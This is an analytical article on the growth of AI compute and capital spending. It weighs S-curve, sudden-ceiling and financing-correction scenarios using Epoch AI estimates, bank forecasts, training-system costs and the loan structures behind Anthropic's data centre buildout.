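The clearest slowdown on record is in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that buyers received Nvidia and Google chips equal to about 91,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later, or 5.9 times as much. By the same estimates, year-over-year growth for the two makers was still 5.9x in the first quarter of 2024, but fell to 3.4x in the second and 2.6x in the third.

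Sales growth dropped from 6x to 2.5x in one year and has stayed near 2.5x for more than two years, which does not look much like an S-curve. On a logistic curve with the same initial drop, growth would have fallen to 1.2x the next year, and sales would have been almost flat after that. A better explanation is that buyers rushed to get the H100 after ChatGPT's success, and sales then settled into a slower but steady rise.

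Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in its sales figures for the quarter that ended in July 2026. Google's suppliers had no such lull. Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

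OpenAI's plans come closer to an S-curve. Its data centre capacity grew about 3x a year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 GW as an example, which would mean growth of 2.5x a year from 2025 to 2027. OpenAI's target for 2030 is 30 GW, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, so growth after 2027 would slow to an average of about 1.4x a year.

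OpenAI's budget implies a similar slowdown. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company plans to put around $600 billion into chips and data centres by the end of the decade. If that sum covers its compute bills from 2026 to 2030, and the 2026 bill is $50 billion, the bills can grow by about 1.45x a year. At 3x a year, OpenAI would spend the $600 billion before the end of 2028. But OpenAI can raise its target whenever it has enough revenue and willing lenders, so the plan is better evidence of what the company thought it could finance in 2026 than of a firm limit on its spending.

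### Forecasts for capital spending

Analysts mostly forecast that capex growth will slow over two or three years. In the forecasts below, growth declines but stays positive, though some analysts expect capex to go flat or fall. The market research firm TrendForce published its latest forecast on 14 October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The UBS bank's figures come from Read, in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Morgan Stanley's October forecast, reported by 张 in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*, also counts data centre leases, which companies do not report as capex, and spending by neoclouds (newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave).

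| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July 2026 | Hyperscalers | $673 billion (+76%) | +25% | +6% |
| Morgan Stanley, July 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX | | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion (+17%) |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Tencent | $957 billion (+106%) | Over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | |
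| Morgan Stanley, October 2026 | Hyperscalers and neoclouds, with leases | $980 billion (+100%) | $1.58 trillion (+60%) | $1.81 trillion (+14%) |

*Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, an undated note from the investment firm Apollo, shows a similar path. It charts a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' capex will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion by 2030, an average of 19% a year, with growth slowing sharply in 2027.

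The totals cover different companies, so they are not directly comparable, but growth declines in every forecast that gives it for successive years. UBS's forecast for 2026 to 2028 fits a logistic curve, but capex growth in earlier years does not. A logistic curve that grows 1.76x in 2026 and 1.25x in 2027 would grow 1.07x in 2028, almost exactly the 1.06x UBS expects. The same curve would have grown 2.6x in 2025, when hyperscalers' capex grew about 1.7x. Capex has grown at a fairly steady rate for several years, so a slowdown to 1.06x by 2028 would be considerably more abrupt than a logistic curve with that starting rate.

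Forecasts for 2027 also rose during 2026. TrendForce raised its estimate of growth from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In July, Morgan Stanley raised its 2027 forecast by 9% and its 2028 forecast by 10%. If analysts keep raising their forecasts, the slowdown will come later than the table suggests.

But higher capex does not always buy more compute. Morgan Stanley attributed its July increase largely to longer building times and a rise of about 20% in the cost of AI chips. TrendForce estimated in August that memory chips would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). If those shares apply to TrendForce's October totals, spending on memory would rise from about $450 billion to over $1 trillion, while spending on everything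 else would stay at around $500 billion. Some of the extra spending will buy memory for additional machines, but some will only cover higher prices for the same memory. Growth in compute could therefore slow noticeably in 2027 even if capex rises by 60%.

### The developers' compute bills

The developers' own spending shows no such slowdown yet. In November 2026 Anthropic's compute bill was still growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

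The two companies' combined annual revenue has risen even faster, growing 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. By August 2026 it had reached a rate of $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The logistic formula for the S-curve assumes a fixed ceiling. If revenue sets the ceiling and grows as fast as spending, S ÷ K stays the same and spending growth does not slow. For now the two developers' revenue is growing faster than their compute bills, so on this measure S ÷ K is falling.

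Slower capex growth would still slow the developers' compute growth once their share of the world's chips stopped rising. Epoch AI calculates that owners would then have to more than double capex every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep the developers' compute growing 4x a year. None of the forecasts above has capex doubling in any year after 2026.

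## A sudden stop at a ceiling: the kink

A kink has a simpler formula than the S-curve, because spending keeps its full growth rate right up to the ceiling:

S(t) = the smaller of K and S(0) × gᵗ

K is the ceiling, as before, and g is the yearly growth factor. The training budget in the S-curve example starts at $200 million and has a ceiling of $10 billion. With a kink, it reaches $700 million after one year, $2.5 billion after two and $8.6 billion after three. It still grows 3.5x in the third year, when growth on the S-curve has slowed to 2.3x. About six weeks after the end of that year, it reaches $10 billion and stops growing.

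The argument for a kink starts from the fact that training budgets grow by a large factor each year and must have a ceiling somewhere. Epoch AI puts this year's AI capex at almost 1% of gross world product, so if it grew 1.7x a year, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy within about a decade. A budget that grows 3.5x a year is at only 29% of its ceiling a year before reaching it, so there still seems to be plenty of room.

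Fast growth also means that the height of the ceiling has little effect on the date of the stop.

| Yearly growth in spending | Share of the ceiling one year before the stop | Delay if the ceiling is twice as high | Delay if it is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x (training budgets) | 29% | 7 months | 1.8 years |
| 2.35x (the largest training systems, discussed below) | 43% | 10 months | 2.7 years |
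| 1.7x (hyperscalers' capex) | 59% | 16 months | 4.3 years |

Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about how much investors will pay for a training run therefore disagree by less than two years about when budgets stop growing.

Neither fact rules out an S-curve, which also has fast early growth and a ceiling. The kink also assumes that developers don't slow down until they have to. Competition makes this plausible, because a developer that holds back early may lose customers to rivals that don't. Lengthening lead times make it less plausible, because they would slow developers well below the ceiling.

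### The price of the next training system

Nesov (2025) added dates and prices to the argument in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post is about training systems, meaning all the machines that work together on a frontier run, plus their buildings and power equipment. A training system costs far more than the training budget of a single run.

| Year | Training system | Computing power (FLOP per second) | Cost to build |
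|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2×10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 1×10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1×10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5×10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | | $770 billion |

Computing power grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55x a year. The cost grows 2.35x a year from 2024 to 2026, and at that rate would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible, but $770 billion probably out of reach unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then. Funding would therefore stop growing sometime between 2028 and 2030, and compute growth would drop from 3.55x to 1.4x a year.

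From 2022 to 2028, the computing power of training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold. The time needed to repeat that at the lower rate is:

ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) = 7.60 ÷ 0.336 = 22.6 years

After six years of growth, developers would need more than 22 years, until about 2050, to achieve as much growth again. This wait depends heavily on the residual growth rate. It would be 29 years at 1.3x a year and 19 years at 1.49x. In this projection, growth drops to the residual rate at once because developers buy each training system new, whereas growth in installed compute would take several years to slow that far.

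Spending has since risen so much that the 2028 system's $140 billion cost no longer looks borderline. Nesov assumed in 2025 that a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion of capex a year, so the system would have taken up nearly two years of one company's capex. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the hyperscalers' combined capex at $777 billion in 2026, and $140 billion is 18% of that. The 2030 system still looks implausible, since it would cost about as much as that combined total. The ceiling may be well above what it seemed in 2025, but if system costs grow 2.35x a year, doubling the ceiling delays the stop by only ten months.

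### Counting chips instead of dollars

A commenter on Nesov's post used the supply of chips to estimate the slowdown. The compute of a training run is calculated by multiplying the computing power per square millimetre of chip, the area of chips produced worldwide, the share of that area the run uses, and the length of the run. The commenter expected the first three factors to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year for the following three years, or about 3.3x a year combined, close to Nesov's 3.55x. Production could grow that fast because AI chips took up only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity and could displace other products.

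After funding levelled off, the run's share of the world's chips would stop rising. The commenter guessed that production would then grow 1.3x a year and efficiency 1.2x, for combined growth of 1.56x a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years, compared with 22.6 years at 1.4x.

One possible reason for the gap was chip designers' profit. If their customers' spending stopped growing, the designers might have to compete on price. Nesov replied that eliminating their profit margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%. The same money would then buy 2.5 times as much computing, a one-time gain that would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years. If the price cut came quickly, compute growth could briefly speed up after spending stopped growing.

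Nesov then dropped the assumption that spending would stay completely flat, and looked at what happened after the dot-com boom. The largest telecom projects of around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, a hyperscaler could afford three or four times as much in a year. If the largest AI companies of 2050 could spend three times $140 billion a year, and put two years of capex into one training system, it would cost $840 billion. That is a sixfold increase over 22 years, or nearly 1.1x a year. Multiplying this by 1.4x for price-performance gives compute growth of about 1.55x a year.

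Both sides accepted 1.55x as roughly plausible for 2028 to 2045, which brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Nesov added that investment would probably crash in the early 2030s and recover from a lower level rather than rise steadily. Their agreement is not strong evidence for 1.55x, because the commenter allowed that production and efficiency could easily grow only 1.2x each, which gives 1.44x, and the dot-com comparison is a single case.

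Another participant thought that even 1.4x might be too high. Better chips require more and more research, and chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If sales stopped growing, improvements in efficiency might almost cease. Nesov answered that price-performance had kept improving after growth in the number of transistors on a chip mostly stopped, so the old trend was a reasonable starting point, though the slowdown would be deeper if that trend failed. The objection applies to any long plateau. Developers have been buying chips in a boom, and a residual growth rate measured during it may not hold after it ends.

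### The share of the world's chips

A developer can also hit a ceiling while capex is still rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If the two companies' compute grew 4x a year and the world's grew 3x, as in Epoch AI's earlier illustration, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years and pass 100% after 5.6 years.

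This is a kink in the growth of the developers' compute. Their compute can grow 4x a year only until they run out of other companies' chips to take over, and after that only as fast as the world total. This drop would be fairly mild, from 4x to 3x a year, and a larger one would follow when capex stopped growing. The first drop could come sooner than in the illustration. If the world total grew 2.6x a year, as it did in the year to November 2026, the two companies would reach 80% of it in a little over three years. Epoch AI points out that developers would reach the limit sooner if four or five of them were expanding. The five largest already use nearly half of the total, and if their compute grew 4x a year while the total grew 3x, they would need all of it in about two and a half years.

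However much lenders and investors provide, developers can't hold more than 100% of the world's AI compute, but they would probably approach that ceiling gradually. Google and Meta own about a third of the compute, and they use much of it for recommender systems or, in Google's case, rent it to cloud customers. A developer that wants those chips has to outbid people who already have a profitable use for them. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the 30% rise in the price of a chip-hour in 2026. Further price increases would slow the developers' growth well before they held 80% of the total.

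### JPMorgan's plateau

JPMorgan's November 2026 forecast, by the strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum, comes closest to a kink of any bank forecast. According to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026), they expect AI capex to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, but think quarter-to-quarter growth will slow sharply by early 2028 and might stop.

They forecast a plateau and also warn about financing. They expect AI companies to raise $450 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up 22% from $368 billion in 2026, in a year when capex nearly doubles. Riskier loans and bonds would bring in another $65 billion, and securitised debt $25–35 billion. The bond market is close to its limit, so over five years the industry would need $2.9 trillion of equity, most of it from the companies' own cash flow. Much of the money raised in 2027 would pay for projects in 2028, because builders need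 funds before they start.

JPMorgan also expects the industry to add 151 GW of data centres from 2027 to 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027. But if quarterly spending doubled steadily during 2027 and levelled off only at the end of the year, it would then run at about $1.9 trillion a year and total about $9 trillion over the five years. The two forecasts are consistent if spending levels off well before the end of 2027 or falls later. They could also be consistent if the $7 trillion covers new capacity but not the replacement of old chips.

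中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) reports that JPMorgan foresees periods in which companies announce flat capex for the coming quarter, but does not know how investors would react. Lenders would find the supply of new debt easier to predict, but the end of growth could unsettle shareholders.

Vanguard charts a consensus of analysts' forecasts that has an even clearer kink.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capex | Growth over the year |
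|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | 1.2x |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.97x |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.6x |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7x |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9x |
| 2027 | About $1.1 trillion | 1.4x |
| 2028 | About $1.2 trillion | 1.1x |
| 2029 | About $1.1 trillion | 0.9x |
| 2030 | About $1.2 trillion | 1.1x |

Growth speeds up for three years and then largely disappears within two, whereas on a logistic curve it would decline from the start. Yearly totals can make a sudden stop look gradual, so the 1.4x in 2027 could reflect one. If spending grew 1.87x a year until February 2027 and then went flat, the total for 2027 would be about 1.4x that of 2026.

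A full stop in February 2027 is hard to believe when TrendForce expects growth of 60% that year and JPMorgan expects nearly 100%. Analysts may have been slow to raise their longer forecasts. Apollo charts a consensus forecast of roughly $2 trillion in capex in 2030, which is also far above Vanguard's.

JPMorgan's own equity analysts were more optimistic in September. *摩根大通：“开源冲击”、“AI安全”都不是问题* (龙) reports that a team including Gokul Hariharan expected seven companies to raise their capex from $933 billion in 2026 to $1.58 trillion in 2027, with room for more growth after that. The team pointed out that the large cloud companies' net debt was only 13% of their equity, that their cloud sales were accelerating and that they could issue shares. It expected the main constraint in 2027 to be the supply of chipmaking machines. Such a shortage could hold back compute even while companies still had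 money to spend.

东方财富网 collects other forecasts for 2027, which range from growth of about 25%, from the research firm Entext, to Goldman Sachs's 50%. For 2028, Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% rather than level off. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 GW of data centres. The 2027 forecasts differ by more than growth would fall in the first year of an S-curve, so we cannot yet use them to tell a kink from a smoother path.

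### Ceilings that bend

In the kink, the ceiling is a fixed sum that spending cannot exceed. Lenders rarely set such a limit. They usually ask for more interest or better protection as borrowing rises, and borrowers give up their least profitable projects first.

In August 2026, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds (ANI, 2026, *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*). The bank attributed weak prices for AI-related bonds to buyers wanting better terms on new issues, not to a lack of capacity. At the $450 billion a year it expects for 2027, the $1.7 trillion would last almost four years. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the bank's November view that the bond market is nearly full, unless capacity depends on the interest rate borrowers are willing to pay.

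*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) describes the same change from a lender's side. Brill manages bonds for Invesco, an investment company that may own some of this debt. Lenders have begun to ask for faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and they prefer finished data centres to building sites. When investors began to worry about Oracle's financing needs, its borrowing costs rose relative to those of safer borrowers. But investment-grade companies in general still paid only a little under 0.8 percentage points more interest than government bonds did.

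Brill also explains why lenders have kept lending. Since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion, nearly as much as their debt, which has risen by $365 billion. Invesco expects their free cash flow, the cash left after capex, to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. On that path, they could need to borrow less from 2028, which would ease pressure on the bond market, but the path depends partly on capex growth slowing.

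Higher interest alone would stop a profitable project only if the increase were severe. Anthropic's lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more for debt without Broadcom's backing. On a $38 billion data centre, that difference would add about $1 billion a year. 龙 reports a JPMorgan calculation in which a developer earns $20–40 billion a year from each gigawatt, compared with about $10 billion in 2025. An extra $1 billion hardly matters at the higher revenue, but at the 2025 level it is a tenth of sales and could make a weak project unprofitable. Since projects differ in how much they earn, rising interest would remove them a few at a time, and spending would slow gradually as it approached its ceiling. A kink is more likely if lenders refuse to lend instead of asking for better terms.

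The ceiling can also rise while spending approaches it. In June 2026 JPMorgan increased its forecast of worldwide AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, partly because it expected more borrowing, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the ceiling grows by a factor c each year, spending reaches it after:

ln(K ÷ S) ÷ (ln g − ln c) years

If spending starts at a tenth of the ceiling and grows 3.5x a year, it reaches a fixed ceiling in 1.8 years. If the ceiling grows 1.5x a year, spending reaches it in 2.7 years, less than a year later. The ceiling's growth has a larger effect after that, because spending can keep growing 1.5x a year with it. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, training compute would then grow 2.1x a year instead of 1.4x. There would still be a kink, but compute growth would not fall to the residual rate until revenue also stopped growing.

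### Several developers, several ceilings

Frontier spending is the largest training budget of any developer, so it may not visibly slow when one developer stops increasing its budget. Suppose a developer reaches its ceiling at a training budget of $1 billion, while a rival's budget is half as large but still growing 3.5x a year. The rival catches up in about seven months. Frontier models come out only every few months, so an observer might not notice the pause.

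Now take five developers whose training budgets all start at $200 million and grow 3.5x a year, but have ceilings of $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion.

| Year | Largest budget | Growth | All five budgets together | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.2 billion | | $1.0 billion | |
| 1 | $0.7 billion | 3.5x | $3.5 billion | 3.5x |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | 3.5x | $10.4 billion | 3.0x |
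| 3 | $8.6 billion | 3.5x | $23.6 billion | 2.3x |
| 4 | $16 billion | 1.9x | $31 billion | 1.3x |
| 5 | $16 billion | 1.0x | $31 billion | 1.0x |

Every developer's spending has a kink, but total spending slows almost like the S-curve in the earlier example, which grew 3.0x, 2.3x and 1.6x in years 2 to 4. The largest budget keeps its full growth rate two years longer than the total does, then its growth drops suddenly. An analyst who tracks only the largest run would therefore see a sharper break than one who tracks the top five or ten models.

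The ceilings in this example differ sixteenfold and are independent, but real developers borrow from many of the same lenders and buy chips from the same few suppliers. If those lenders withdrew, all the developers would have to stop increasing their spending at about the same time, and total spending would have a kink too.

### Two earlier breaks

The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, shows an abrupt slowdown. Its editors reported in 2014 that the speed of the machine in last place had grown 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, but only 55% a year since then. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines did not slow until about 2013, because a few very large systems made up for the slower growth at the bottom. Growth therefore slowed at different times in different parts of the list, as in the example of the five developers.

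It is less clear that a ceiling on budgets caused the break. The financial crisis came in 2008, but a few years earlier chipmakers had become unable to raise clock speeds with each generation, so hardware was also improving more slowly in some respects. The TOP500 is good evidence that growth in computing power can drop quickly and stay down, but weaker evidence for the kink, in which the slowdown comes from spending hitting a ceiling.

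Hyperscalers' capex stopped growing for a year in 2023. In Vanguard's figures, it rose by 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, then fell by 3% in 2023. In 2026 the companies are spending five times the roughly $155 billion a year that someone would have forecast by treating that pause as a ceiling.

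## A fall after a financing correction

In a kink, investors and lenders refuse to fund further growth but keep funding spending at its current level. In a correction, they stop funding the current level too, so spending falls below its peak. Investment can also fall without lenders changing their minds, because owners have finished expanding, as on the S-curve in capacity.

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion a year on data centres, with $65 billion from its own cash flow and $35 billion from new borrowing, and its cash flow doesn't change the next year. If lenders lend another $35 billion, spending stays flat. If they lend nothing, it drops to $65 billion. If they also demand repayment of $10 billion that the company had planned to refinance, it drops to $55 billion.

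These proportions are fairly realistic. Five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). If that funding disappeared and nothing replaced it, capex would fall by more than a third. But the companies could issue shares, stop buying back their own or spend their cash reserves, so losing the bond market alone would probably reduce capex by less.

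### From a revenue shortfall to cancelled orders

Data centre owners spend before they collect revenue, and several analysts doubt that enough revenue will come. The research firm Gartner calculates that data centres need to bring in $8.5 trillion through 2030 but expects $3.6 trillion at most (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics estimates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers must rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the hyperscalers' spending (新浪财经, 2026, *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%*). Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard cites studies that put the required revenue at $2.5–3 trillion a year by 2030, about 14 times the current level (华尔街见闻, 2026, *AI崩盘终极推演*).

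A tenfold rise over four years requires growth of 1.8x a year, and a 14-fold rise requires 1.9x. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7x in 2025, so revenue growth could slow a lot and still be fast enough. But it would have to stay near 2x every year until 2030, even as revenue becomes much larger. Redwood thinks this is possible only if AI displaces existing companies and workers far faster than it has so far.

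About 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales come from 1% of their customers, and Perkins says most of these customers are loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If that is right, investors are indirectly paying for much of the revenue that lenders count on for repayment, and that revenue could shrink along with venture funding.

A revenue shortfall hurts a developer because its rent stays the same. Suppose it signs leases that cost $40 billion a year, expecting revenue of $60 billion. If revenue comes in a third lower, all of it goes to rent and nothing is left for staff. The developer must then either stop paying rent or raise money from investors who have just seen it miss its target.

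If the company renting the machines stops paying, the loss passes to their owner, then to the owner's lenders or to any supplier that guaranteed the rent. Lenders who have taken losses, or fear them, charge similar borrowers more. The weakest borrowers already pay high rates. Perkins says some newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, have borrowed at up to 15%. For a $38 billion data centre financed entirely with debt, a rate of 15% rather than 6% would add $3.4 billion a year in interest.

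Owners respond by cancelling what they can, which is easiest for data centres they haven't started building. A half-built data centre earns nothing until it is finished, so owners have good reason to complete those already under construction. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics expects this to spread a fall in investment over time, provided demand for AI services holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

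A kink can also turn into a correction without sales to users first falling short. Perkins points out that one AI company's capex is another's revenue, so much of the industry's income lasts only as long as the build-out continues. If cloud companies merely stop increasing their orders, their suppliers' sales stop growing. Investors who bought shares expecting growth may then sell, and suppliers with less valuable shares are less able to guarantee their customers' debts. Perkins therefore thinks slower growth in capex would be enough to end the boom.

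Accounting rules can delay the warning signs. Owners don't record depreciation on a data centre while it's under construction, and developers don't count the rent as a cost until the site opens. When many sites open at about the same time, these costs start together. Perkins thinks this could transform AI companies' finances within 12 months.

### How Anthropic's lenders are protected

For example, Epoch AI traced two sets of loans for Anthropic's $50 billion American buildout, one for computing systems and one for the buildings that will house them.

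| | Computing systems | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $34.5 billion | About $15.2 billion |
| What it pays for | More than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems | Five sites with 1.43 GW of power for computers |
| Borrower | A company set up for this deal | A separate company for each site |
| Who pays the rent | Anthropic, on a five-year lease | Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the space to Anthropic |
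| Guarantor | Broadcom, for $30 billion of the debt | Google, for part of the losses |
| Collateral | The TPU machines | The finished data centres |

Both guarantors profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, but neither lends any money. Lenders trust them because they have longer track records and more varied income than Anthropic or Fluidstack. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPUs, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines.

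Suppose this happened with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding, and the machines sold for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and the lenders of that portion are paid first, so they would receive the full $13.8 billion. Broadcom would owe them the other $16.2 billion, well within its reported maximum of $29 billion. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion would get nothing. Broadcom would avoid a loss only if the machines sold for at least 87% of the debt.

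Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak. Used machines would then sell for little, and Broadcom's chip sales would probably be falling. The guarantee protects most of the lenders, but it transfers their risk to Broadcom, which also depends on demand for AI.

When Anthropic announced the project, the rent was large compared with its revenue. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at 6% interest would take about $8 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By May 2026 revenue had passed $47 billion a year, so the same rent would take about a sixth of it. The loans looked much safer after six months, but only because revenue had grown fivefold.

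A credit squeeze would probably hurt later deals more than this one. The lenders have already committed the money for the TPUs and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone call this deal the first in a programme of more than 20 GW through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the programme would need almost $700 billion, most of it from lenders who have yet to commit.

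The data centre loans carry a different risk, because the companies borrowed before construction began. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to fund finishing the buildings. Google's guarantee takes effect only when Fluidstack's lease begins, so it would not help lenders if TeraWulf ran out of money during construction. The $3.2 billion of debt for this site pays 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI thinks may reflect possible delays and the limits of Google's support. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs, so someone may have to finance a second set of chips to keep the buildings in use.

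### How close financing is to its limit

Epoch AI concluded from this case in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. It expects later deals to become larger and cheaper if Anthropic pays on time, because lenders will have a payment record to judge by.

Anthropic's buildout is good evidence that lenders will fund very large projects during a boom, but weaker evidence of whether they would do so in a correction, because they made their decisions before any such deal had gone wrong.

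By November the Bank of England was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. Morningstar reports that the Bank put hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. That is almost five years of capex at the 2026 rate. The Bank also warned that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

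Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can keep such commitments off its balance sheet. Meta sold 80% of the $30 billion project to an investment firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta supports that debt by promising to rent the site for 20 years. The contract splits those years into five four-year leases, so only a small part of the debt appears in Meta's accounts. Perkins estimates hidden liabilities of this kind at $1.5–2 trillion across the AI industry.

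The Bank did not forecast a collapse, and a recent sell-off suggests that markets can absorb some bad news. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank found little effect on other markets.

The hyperscalers' cash flow is a better guide to how far they would have to cut capex if they could not borrow. By October 2026, both Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow. Invesco expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027, when analysts expect capex of about $1.1 trillion. Without outside money, they would have to cut that capex by about 18% to bring free cash flow to zero, or by more if they also had to pay dividends and repay debt. A cut of half would require their income to fall as well.

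Anthropic is much more exposed. Its securities filing of November 2026 showed revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, after a rise of 144% the quarter before. A year of growth at the slower rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7, so the slowdown alone is not a sign of distress. But its $895 billion of commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it made an operating loss in that quarter. It can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors cover the difference.

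The evidence on both sides is compatible because Epoch AI asked whether lenders would finance the next round of expansion, while the Bank of England asked what would happen if expectations changed. In mid-2026, lenders were willing to finance it. Since Epoch AI published its study, the sums at risk have grown and Anthropic's margin for error has shrunk, but lenders have not withdrawn.

### Forecasts of falling investment

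Capital Economics forecasts a mild correction. Redwood expects the largest cloud companies to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and notes projections of $1 trillion or more for 2027. Redwood forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027, then fall by about 10% in 2028. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, a 10% fall would bring it to $900 billion, still more than in 2026.

The firm expects share prices to fall first. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports its forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, will end 2027 at 17% below its early October 2026 peak. The firm estimates a small effect on American economic growth. Redwood puts it at 0.1 percentage points, according to *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (央广网, 2026), and Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, puts it at about 0.3 points. Shearing expects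 more of the damage to fall on Taiwan and Korea, which make much of the equipment.

In Perkins's far worse scenario, the boom ends in early 2028, technology shares fall by 40% and the drop in AI capex takes about 2 percentage points off American GDP. Two per cent of GDP is over $600 billion, and American technology companies invest about $1 trillion a year in AI, so capex would have to fall by more than half unless knock-on effects account for much of the loss.

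In this scenario, the hyperscalers survive, but newer cloud companies and independent model developers default, which costs lenders $125–190 billion. Such defaults could badly hurt frontier training, because OpenAI and Anthropic are independent developers. Google and Meta could use income from their other businesses to keep training large models.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has modelled a sharp cut in technology capital spending combined with a fall in asset prices. Together, these would reduce world output by about 1.2% over two years, according to 第一财经's *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (2026). The IMF presents this as a risk, not its main forecast.

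Most forecasters still expect capex to grow in 2028, but Apollo warns that slower growth from 2027 will leave the buildout more exposed to higher financing costs and political opposition. Apollo has an interest in the boom continuing because its funds led the lending for Anthropic's TPUs.

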